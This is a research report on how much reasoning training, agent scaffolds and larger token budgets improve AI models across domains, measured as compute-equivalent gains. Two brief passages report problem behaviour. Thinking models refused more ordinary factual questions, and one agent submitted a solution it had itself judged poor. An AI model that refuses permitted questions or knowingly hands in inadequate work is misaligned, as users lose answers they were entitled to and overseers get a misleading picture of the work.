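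Nobody has measured a similar curve for reasoning training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the gains from this training probably grow with scale, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. The gains from some other enhancements could shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that data filtering helps at low compute but hurts when compute is plentiful.

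Testing every domain on the same model removes part of the problem, but the ranking of domains might still change on a larger model. For example, a model that never completes a hacking task has no successes to learn from, so reasoning training might raise its mathematics score and leave its hacking score at zero. A larger model that sometimes succeeded at hacking could improve on both.

### Tasks that plain models cannot do

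A plain language model scores zero on many agent tasks at any size, so C′ cannot be estimated for them. Davidson and colleagues suggest two workarounds. Researchers can use tests on which plain models do reasonably well, such as HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but only a few domains have such tests. Or they can compare one scaffold with another on the same agent test. For example, a developer could put models of several sizes into the same simple scaffold, measure how their scores rise with training compute, and use that relationship to estimate how much extra compute would match the gain from a better scaffold.

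The second solution gives a usable number, but with a different baseline. A CEG for hacking measured from a model with a simple scaffold excludes the scaffold's contribution. Comparing it with a CEG for mathematics measured from a plain model would make enhancements look less important for hacking than they are.

### Flattering comparisons

Researchers who invent a technique have more reason to compare it with a larger model on tests where the larger model does badly. Published comparisons may therefore overrepresent tests where extra compute helps little.

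The coding puzzles that a model wrote for its own training show how much the baseline matters. Their CEG of over 22 compares the fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning for coding. In a separate experiment, a small model solved 7.5% of problems without fine-tuning, 21.5% after fine-tuning on a larger model's unchecked solutions, and 38.2% after fine-tuning on solutions that had passed a check by running the code. The whole procedure added 31 points, of which the check, its distinctive part, added only 17. If returns to scale were the same, measuring from the model fine-tuned on unchecked solutions would cut the exponent in the CEG nearly in half.

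Comparisons between different model families are less reliable. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on explanations generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated that it was between 4 and 24 times Orca's and took the geometric midpoint, 10, as the CEG. The two models also had different designs and training data, and the estimate excludes the compute used to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only two of their 13 estimates, those for Orca and Toolformer, compare different families.

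Models with a poor balance of size and data, such as the largest PaLM, also distort the estimates, but they affect comparisons between domains less. If the imbalance makes compute look less useful by the same proportion on every test, it inflates every exponent by the same proportion, and the ranking of the tests does not change. For example, if PaLM's imbalance had reduced the measured returns to scale by a third on every test, correcting for it would lower the fitted CEG on MATH from 1,700 to about 140 and the one on GSM8K from 5 to about 3.

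As Davidson and colleagues argue, many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. But this argument gives little support to any ranking of domains, because the estimates for different domains come from different papers and may be biased by different amounts.

### Compute at the time of use

The CEG doesn't count inference compute. AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, writes many candidate programs for each problem and submits ten of them. A version with about 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger version had used about 100 times as much training compute, so the CEG of writing a thousand times as many candidates is over 100.

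However, the larger model has about 30 times as many parameters, so each of its candidates takes about 30 times as much compute to generate. The smaller model wrote a thousand times as many candidates, so it used about 33 times as much inference compute per problem.

Davidson and colleagues list the cost per use next to each CEG, which is enough for judging one enhancement. To compare domains, researchers also need to give the model the same token budget in each, or show how the score changes with the budget. Otherwise, a domain where the model gets a thousand attempts may seem to benefit more from enhancements than one where it gets a single attempt.

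### Estimates of total software progress

Measuring all improvements in methods and data together might make it unnecessary to add up individual enhancements. Researchers call these combined improvements software progress, or algorithmic progress, and express them as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

In its 2026 review of these estimates, Epoch AI found central values between 3 and 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. Its own best guess for all training, including post-training, was about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

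One common method picks a level of capability, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. This can give enormous estimates, as Minerva's line did. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold improvement each month, or more than 200 million-fold a year.

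Epoch AI concludes that none of the estimates fully captures post-training progress, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it. The only rate it lists specifically for post-training is 3x per year, from an Anthropic safety policy that called the figure an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would overstate progress on whatever is easy to measure.

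These figures can't show how the gains differ between domains. Most of them mainly describe pre-training, and they usually rest on one overall measure of capability. A rate of 10 times a year could therefore reflect equal progress in every domain, or very large progress in mathematics and none in persuasion.

### Other units

The simplest alternative to the CEG is the number of points gained. It requires no compute data and works for agents as well as plain models. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) used it to study reinforcement learning on 16 benchmarks in three domains, and added a second measure, the odds ratio. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 90% to 95% multiplies them by 2.1, so the odds ratio gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. Neither measure shows how difficult the newly solved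 questions were or how much a larger model would have gained. Points are most useful for comparing several enhancements on the same test.

Time horizons have the advantage of being measured in time, a unit that doesn't depend on the test. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated them for nine benchmarks. By early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in tasks that required operating a computer through its screen. An enhancement that doubled the horizon in two domains would have the same proportional effect in each, and this comparison doesn't require knowing any model's training compute.

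Task length works as a unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR found a strong relationship in competitive programming and almost none in questions about videos, where models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones. The price of a freelance programming job didn't predict success either. Many benchmarks also had no record of how long people took, so METR estimated the times. For one mathematics contest, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

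Even where the relationship holds, the same horizon can mean different things in different domains. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* reports that the best systems at the time scored just over 40% on a set of simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds, while models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that an eight-hour horizon corresponds to eight hours of work by someone new to the job, and that its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Persuasion has no obvious horizon, because a longer conversation is not a harder task in the way that a longer program is.

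A gain can also be expressed in months of progress, meaning how long models would normally take to improve by the same amount. METR makes this kind of comparison when it places computer use about two years behind mathematics and software. Months are easy to understand, but they have the same weakness as the CEG, because the same improvement equals more months in a domain where progress is slower. METR found that time horizons doubled about every 3 months in a mathematics contest and every 20 months in self-driving, so a fourfold improvement would equal about 6 months of progress in the contest and 40 months in driving.

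The amount of progress in a month also varies. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, though possibly less on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The comparison is partly circular too, because the enhancements helped produce the progress they are measured against.

Latent ability scores treat benchmarks as imperfect measurements of an ability that can't be observed directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together on one scale. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark, without assuming any relationship between capability and compute. The method could show how much an enhancement improves a model overall, but a single score for each model averages over the differences between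 domains. Separate scores for mathematics and persuasion would preserve those differences, though a point on one scale would not necessarily equal a point on the other.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparing gains across domains requires a controlled experiment, whatever the unit. A fair comparison of CEGs starts with one family of models, trained close to compute-optimally and tested in every domain. The same flaws in the models then affect all the results, though they may not cancel out completely.

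The enhancement, the baseline and the token budget must also be the same in each domain. If the baseline is a plain model for mathematics but a model in a simple scaffold for hacking, the two gains measure different things. Researchers can test several enhancements together, but they should measure the combined gain directly. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several pre-training improvements, the total gain was 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

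Finally, researchers must measure the returns to scale in each domain, using at least three models without the enhancement, the best of which scores at least as high as the enhanced model. If none scores that high, reporting a lower bound on the gain is safer than extrapolating a fitted line. Several tests per domain would show whether gains differ more between domains than within them. Within mathematics, Minerva's gains differed by a factor of 340, as estimated from the fitted line.

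Testing the same enhancement in every domain is sometimes pointless, since a calculator doesn't make a model more persuasive. Researchers could instead compare the best enhancement available in each domain at equal cost. That is closer to what developers and attackers do, but the result also depends on how much effort people have put into each domain.

The 2023 review's estimates for chain-of-thought prompting on Anthropic's models come close to meeting the conditions, because they cover one technique and one model family on eight tests. But they rely on only two model sizes, and none of the tests covered software, hacking or persuasion.

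## How much did reasoning training add, and on which tasks?

Reasoning training gave the first reasoning models a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 10 on tests of mathematics and science, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100. It added little in creative writing or in working out where a photo was taken. These estimates come from a handful of models, and they combine two gains, because a reasoning model is better trained than the model it was built from and also writes far more before it answers.

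### How the training works

In many reasoning tasks, a program can check the outcome automatically. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why such training became central to models like o1 and DeepSeek-R1. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on a reward model that predicted human preferences, whereas a mathematics problem with a known answer needs no such judge. A typical version works like this:

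1. Developers start with a pre-trained model, often after fine-tuning it on examples of long written reasoning.
2. They give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass certain tests.
3. The model writes several attempts, each a long chain of thought that ends in an answer.
4. A checker rewards the attempts that end correctly, whatever the steps in between looked like.
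5. An algorithm adjusts the model's connection strengths so that text like that in the rewarded attempts becomes more likely, and text like that in the failed ones less likely.
6. The cycle repeats over a large number of problems.

Models trained this way learn to check their work, drop an approach that isn't working and try another, all of which takes text. The training therefore makes a model somewhat better at a given answer length and lets it make good use of much longer answers. A CEG doesn't account for inference compute, so both improvements count as gains from training.

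### The 2025 estimates

Epoch AI published its estimates in August 2025. It fitted a sigmoid curve of test score against training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and used the curve to compare each reasoning model with the non-reasoning model it probably came from.

A standard sigmoid has a simple form when scores are written as the odds of a right answer. The odds rise as a power of training compute:

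odds = k × C^m

If the plain model lies on the curve, the CEG is the reasoning model's odds divided by the plain model's, raised to the power 1/m. Suppose m is 0.5, the plain model scores 50% and the reasoning model scores 75%. The odds triple from 1 to 3, so the CEG is 3², or 9. Estimates become unreliable as scores near a test's ceiling, because each extra point changes the CEG more. In this example, one more point for the reasoning model would raise the CEG by about 11% from a score of 75%, but by about 60% from a score of 95%.

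On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 at its high reasoning setting had a CEG of roughly 9 over GPT-4o. Epoch AI also estimated CEGs for other versions of o1 and for o3, using GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests: the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of the AIME, an American high-school contest.

Anthropic's Claude was the only other usable model family. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch AI lacked compute estimates for Gemini. The Claude estimates assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The CEGs again fell between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably took less than 20% of the compute already spent on the non-reasoning models.

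The most useful comparison between tasks comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens. Its CEG was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The model, the enhancement and the maximum budget were the same for both tests, which removes several of the usual distortions. This difference is small next to the 340-fold difference that Minerva's fitted lines gave between two mathematics tests. The order of the tests also varied between developers, since OpenAI's models had higher CEGs on the mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models had the reverse.

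The estimates have other problems. Newer models in a family have better pre-training methods as well as more compute, so the calculation overstates the benefit of compute and understates the CEG of reasoning. Some of the test questions may have leaked into training data. The calculation also divides by the plain model's actual compute, so if GPT-4o scored above its family's curve, the excess would count as a gain from reasoning. Epoch AI considers the figures highly uncertain but thinks they are strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks.

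### Better training or longer thinking?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", so Epoch AI tried to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from thinking time. It counted the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the gain from training, and the rest as the gain from thinking time. Each contributed about half of the total. CEGs multiply, so half of a CEG of 10 is about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

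This split overstates the gain from training, because some of that gain came from longer answers. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20.

Ord corrects for this by plotting scores against the number of tokens written. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different budgets lie close to a straight line when the token scale is logarithmic, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits slightly below that line. The vertical gap between them is the boost from reinforcement learning at an equal number of tokens. The rest of the climb, along the line to the largest budget, is the boost from longer thinking. In percentage points, his results are:

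| Test | Total gain | Reinforcement learning | Longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Longer thinking accounts for 63% of the gain on the science test and 92% on the mock AIME. Reinforcement learning alone gave a similar boost on all three tests, slightly larger in science, so nearly all of the advantage for mathematics came from longer thinking. A straight line exaggerates this on the mock AIME, where the plain model scored close to zero, but Ord finds the same ordering with an S-curve.

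The training still matters under this division, because it taught the model to use a chain of thought about 30 times as long. A model without this training might not have improved as much if it were just told to keep writing.

A rough check supports the size of the estimate. Ord cites two earlier studies in which increasing inference compute a thousandfold had about the same effect as increasing training compute a hundredfold. At that rate, writing 30 times as many tokens is equivalent to using about ten times the training compute, which is also Epoch AI's central figure.

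Newer models need less of that extra thinking to reach the same score. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Epoch AI also points out that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it could not do before with any amount of thinking.

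Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that a rising token count can mean that models are doing larger tasks. It reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending more relative to what a human would cost on the same task. This distinction matters more for agents whose tasks have grown from minutes to hours than for Ord's three tests, where the questions stayed the same.

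### Which benchmarks improved?

Epoch AI compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its database that had scores for both. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning training barely improved scores on some benchmarks, including GeoBench and Lech Mazur's Writing benchmark, which tests creative fiction. OpenAI also reported minimal gains in personal writing and editing when it compared o1-preview with GPT-4o. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on such tasks is close to 1.

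Epoch AI thinks reasoning training probably tends to help more on tasks whose answers a program can easily check. Gains were large in mathematics, which is easy to check, and small in fiction, which is hard to check, but several benchmarks don't fit this pattern.

AidanBench tests how well models produce novel ideas in response to open-ended questions. McLaughlin, Uppuluri and colleagues note in *AidanBench* that these tasks have no clear-cut answers. Even so, o1, two versions of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for good writing and probably trained with more compute than they were.

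GeoBench is an exception in the other direction. A model guesses the latitude and longitude of a photo, and a formula scores the guess by its distance from the true location, so few tasks are easier to check. The difficulty may lie in seeing the clues, which written reasoning would not fix. The scores are also noisy. Epoch AI's *GeoBench* page notes that some of the more expensive models saw as few as 20 photos from one of the maps.

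But reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, a test made up entirely of pictures, so images can't be the whole explanation either. Each picture shows a ball above a set of ramps, and the model must say which of three buckets the ball will land in. Three volunteers got every question right, according to Epoch AI's *VPCT* page. Every model is prompted to work step by step, so the models without reasoning training also wrote out some reasoning.

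The 10% figure probably understates the share of real tasks that gain nothing. Benchmark designers prefer short, closed questions with easily marked answers, and reasoning models do best on those questions.

### A controlled comparison

A better answer requires plain models of several sizes and a baseline that differs only in the reasoning. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) came close by fine-tuning models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on answers from one large "teacher" model. Half of the models learned from answers the teacher wrote with its reasoning mode on, and the other half from its answers to the same prompts with reasoning off. Because the models learned by imitation, the experiment measures the effect of training on reasoning data, not the effect of reinforcement learning itself.

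We can estimate from their scores how large an ordinary model would have to be to match a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters. The last column gives this size, interpolated between the sizes they tested.

| Type of test | Ordinary 3B | Reasoning 3B | Ordinary 7B | Ordinary 14B | Equivalent increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 | 55.4 | 45.0 | 53.6 | over 4.7 |
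| General, open-ended | 52.2 | 64.7 | 56.4 | 66.1 | about 4 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.9 | 63.9 | 76.2 | about 3.5 |
| General, multiple choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 82.3 | about 1.5 |

If the base models had all processed the same amount of text, these ratios are also CEGs. They differ by a factor of at least three. The gains depended on the answer format as well as the subject. Models gained slightly more on open-ended general questions, which included reading comprehension and following instructions, than on multiple-choice mathematics.

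However, the ranking depends on model size. The reasoning data lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores on general multiple-choice tests by 6 points, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores above those of the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model.

Reasoning training on mathematics alone hurt performance in other subjects. The smallest reasoning model scored 8.2% on general open-ended questions, compared with 31.8% for an ordinary model trained on the same problems. At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning model scored only 1.6 points lower. So the same reasoning training can have a CEG well above 1 in mathematics and below 1 elsewhere, at least in small models.

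Boizard and colleagues were mainly interested in how much compute reasoning takes. Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary ones, so they take more compute both to fine-tune on and to generate. At equal fine-tuning compute, training a larger model on ordinary answers usually worked better than training a smaller one on reasoning answers.

### Measurements outside mathematics and code

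Most newer measurements compare one model with its thinking mode on and off, or at different thinking budgets. The model has usually had reasoning training in both cases, so these comparisons mainly measure the gain from longer thinking.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, tested 11 models at several thinking budgets on everyday problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. They measured ability in logits, and the whole leaderboard spans about 3 logits. Going from a low to a medium budget added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative ones and 0.31 on logic, but only 0.17 on problems about satisfying constraints. Going from medium to high added another 0.26 on logic, but only 0.12 to 0.13 on spatial problems and world knowledge. Extra thinking helped in every category, and the gains differed about twofold between categories. The differences may be this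 small partly because a typical GIM problem draws on several abilities at once.

Factual recall improved much less. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking on questions of increasing obscurity. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points but lowered it in some pairs, often because the thinking model refused more questions. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure. Thinking seems to help a model retrieve facts it learned in pre-training, but it can't supply missing ones.

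In the same tests, accuracy rose by about 15 points with each tenfold increase in model size. A gain of 2.3 points is therefore equivalent to making the model about 1.4 times as large, which takes about twice the training compute if the developer increases the training data in proportion. This gives a very rough CEG of 2, compared with about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond.

The long-term trend is just as uneven across tasks. Among open-weight models of equal size, scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 2 points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, a test of pure recall, rose by 0.03 points. These trends reflect every improvement in methods and data, so reasoning training explains only part of the gap.

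The effect of reasoning training on social reasoning is less clear. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families on three tests of "theory of mind", the ability to infer what other people believe, want or feel. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, HiToM, which has questions about what one character believes another character thinks. On HiToM, o3's accuracy fell from 84% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69% at its highest.

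Gong and colleagues conclude that long thinking hurts performance on such tasks, but their limit on output length could also explain the result. Wherever they could, they capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated among outputs of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so the cap may have cut off many of those outputs before the model answered. When the researchers stopped a small Qwen model's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48% to 71%, as one would expect if it had been reaching the cap before answering. The weaker results on the dialogue test, where long answers were less of a problem, are better evidence that the gains from mathematics don't carry over to social reasoning.

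The effect of thinking can also differ within one activity. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, thinking generally helped models remember earlier turns and carry out instructions, but it made almost no difference to whether they held back from actions they should not take. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to apply formal logic even where it leads to conclusions people would reject, and that non-reasoning models with a chain-of-thought prompt often came closer to everyday reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking brings little or no benefit, and notes that this is often true of simple factual questions.

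### Did progress speed up?

If reasoning training was worth as much as these estimates suggest, it should also show up as a break in the overall trend. Epoch AI looked for one in April 2026, using four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of several mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems

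For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a fixed date. A more flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added the next data point and repeated. It also checked whether removing a few data points would change which curve predicted best.

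Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data can't determine the exact shape.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers may not have trained for. The result is weak evidence that progress stayed constant, because only about a year of WeirdML data came from before reasoning models, which is very little for detecting a change of slope.

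The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have worked hardest and programs can check the answers. WeirdML was not among them, although it also tests programming and is graded by a program, so progress may not have sped up on all programming tasks. The study had no measure for biology, persuasion or writing.

The timing also suggests there may be other causes. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the break in METR's time horizon to October. But *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the time horizon's faster trend seems to start in February or March 2024 and includes several models without reasoning training. Developers were increasing inference compute and reinforcement learning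 over the same months, and a trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by 14 ECI points a year among reasoning models and 6 among non-reasoning models. Its data also allow more direct comparisons between pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 more than the last Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 5.7 more than the ordinary version released the same month. At 6 points a year, each of these gains is worth roughly a year of progress, and the 13-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 is worth about two. The margins of error are several points wide, and some of the pairs differ in more than reasoning training.

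### Since the first reasoning models

The CEG estimates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. Repeating the calculation for the latest models would require recent non-reasoning frontier models from which to draw the curve, but Epoch AI classifies every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model.

The compute used for reasoning training has also increased greatly. Ord estimates that reasoning training added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. When reasoning training uses that much compute, a CEG that leaves it out is a less useful measure of the training's efficiency.

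According to Epoch AI, much of developers' work since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to tasks outside mathematics and coding. Experiments on small models suggest this can work. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with responses scored by a reward model, improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics problems with checked answers. It also improved performance on open-ended tasks, where training with checked answers soon stopped helping.

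Medicine is an example of how much the range of training matters. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes two medical models built from Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google. One thinks before answering and the other doesn't. On the hard version of HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers to health questions, thinking added only 0.85 points to the original Gemma model's score. After the medical training, the gap between the two medical models was 9.61 points. On four multiple-choice medical tests, the same training changed the thinking model's scores by less than 0.3 points.

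## How much do scaffolds, tools and larger token budgets add in software, hacking and biology?

Scaffolds added a lot in software in 2024, but in more recent tests elaborate scaffolds did no better than simple ones. In hacking, the largest measured gains come from letting a model work for longer or try again. In biology, tools help models find information, but it is hard to separate the gain from the effects of other changes. Almost none of these results can be converted to a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), because a plain model of any size scores zero on most agent tasks.

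### One turn of the loop

A language model only produces text, and a scaffold turns some of that text into actions. ReAct, the simplest common design, repeats these steps:

1. The scaffold sends the model a prompt that contains the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run a program's tests.
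3. The scaffold finds the action in the text and carries it out on a computer set aside for the purpose.
4. The scaffold adds the result, such as an error message, to the record.
5. The loop starts again, unless the model has submitted an answer or used up its token budget.

Other scaffolds add steps to this loop. In Triframe, which METR built, one copy of the model first gives advice on strategy, then several copies propose actions and others rate them. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell, use much longer prompts and have the model keep a to-do list. Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan.

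Token counts rise quickly in such a loop because the model rereads the record on every turn. METR (2024) counted both the prompt and the new text at each step. By that method, a run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens uses about 5 million tokens, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. The record of a long run can also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so some scaffolds compress the older parts.

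### Software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced models, reports the largest measured gain from scaffolds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks two series of scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. One series pairs the strongest model of each period with a minimal ReAct scaffold, and the other pairs it with the best scaffold outside developers had built by then.

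The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. That could mean a proportional increase or an increase in percentage points. A proportional increase of 40% would raise a score of 40% to 56%, while an increase of 40 points would raise it to 80%.

AISI also found that new models with the minimal scaffold did not catch up with the best agent of the previous generation. This gives a lower bound on the gain, measured in model generations. Let M(n) be the score of generation n with the minimal scaffold and B(n) its score with the best one. The finding is that

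M(n + 1) < B(n)

If scores rise with each generation, a model with the minimal scaffold would have to be more than one generation newer to match the older model with the best scaffold, so the best scaffold was worth more than one generation. The lower bound on a CEG uses the same reasoning, with training compute instead of generations.

A generation is an imprecise unit because new models usually have better training methods as well as more training compute, and some generations bring larger improvements than others. But the comparison can be made without compute figures or a score for a model without a scaffold.

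The comparison also favors scaffolds because it uses the best of many designs, whose developers were trying to score well on the same public benchmark. Some of the gain may not carry over to other programming work.

In AISI's most recent results, which cover models released up to October 2025, the two series began to converge. Better models may need less help because they have learned to plan and to recover from mistakes on their own. Saturation could also explain the convergence, since a scaffold can add at most 25 points once a model with a minimal scaffold solves 75% of the problems. Outside developers also need time to build a scaffold around each new model, so the best scaffold for the latest models may not have existed yet.

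METR found a smaller gain when it tested scaffolds on tasks that hadn't been used to develop them. In 2024, it tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering research questions and estimating quantities. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

The pre-trained version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks in a basic scaffold. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30% in the same scaffold. METR gives the difference as 26 points, about as much as its most elaborate agent gained when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI's fine-tuning therefore improved performance on these tasks about as much as moving up one model generation.

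METR then spent considerable effort on the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and improving the prompts. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose one. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI's fine-tuning had raised the odds of success about eightfold, while METR's additions raised them 1.4-fold.

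The first of these gains may be too high, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model. METR had also excluded some types of task on which a GPT-4 Turbo agent never succeeded, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But better scaffolds may have been possible, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's commercial service and left out several obvious techniques. Two other scaffolds, AutoGPT and a popular version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

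By 2026, companies had put far more work into Claude Code and Codex than METR had put into its own scaffolds, so METR (2026) tested whether the companies' scaffolds did better on its time-horizon tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, it resampled the results many times and recalculated the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we'd expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if there was a difference, Codex was probably worse.

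These results make saturation a less convincing explanation for the convergence on SWE-bench. Models still had room to improve on METR's tasks, yet the more elaborate scaffolds did not help. METR (2026) had recently increased the number of tasks in the set that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

The test compares one working scaffold with another, so it doesn't show that scaffolds add nothing. Claude Code and Codex are also mainly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents worked alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, found the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks small changes to the prompts could bring moderate gains.

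The best scaffold also depends on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If every model is tested in the same scaffold, a difference in scores could therefore come from how well the scaffold suits each model rather than from the models' capabilities.

Raising the token limit from the original 8 million to 32 million also barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR tested the higher limit because performance had not clearly levelled off at 8 million.

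### Larger token budgets in hacking

Hacking agents gained much more from large budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular each ran models on part of their private sets of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns of the loop. Both compressed older parts of the record so the model could keep working.

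Models released in November 2025 benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have understated their ability.

AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. With T for the token budget, and a and c as constants, the relationship is

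success rate = a + c × log₂(T)

For example, AISI describes a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If each further doubling added as much, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

This has the same form as the log-linear relationship between scores and training compute. If tenfold training compute adds b points to the same test, then multiplying the token budget by m has a CEG of

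10^(c × log₂(m) / b)

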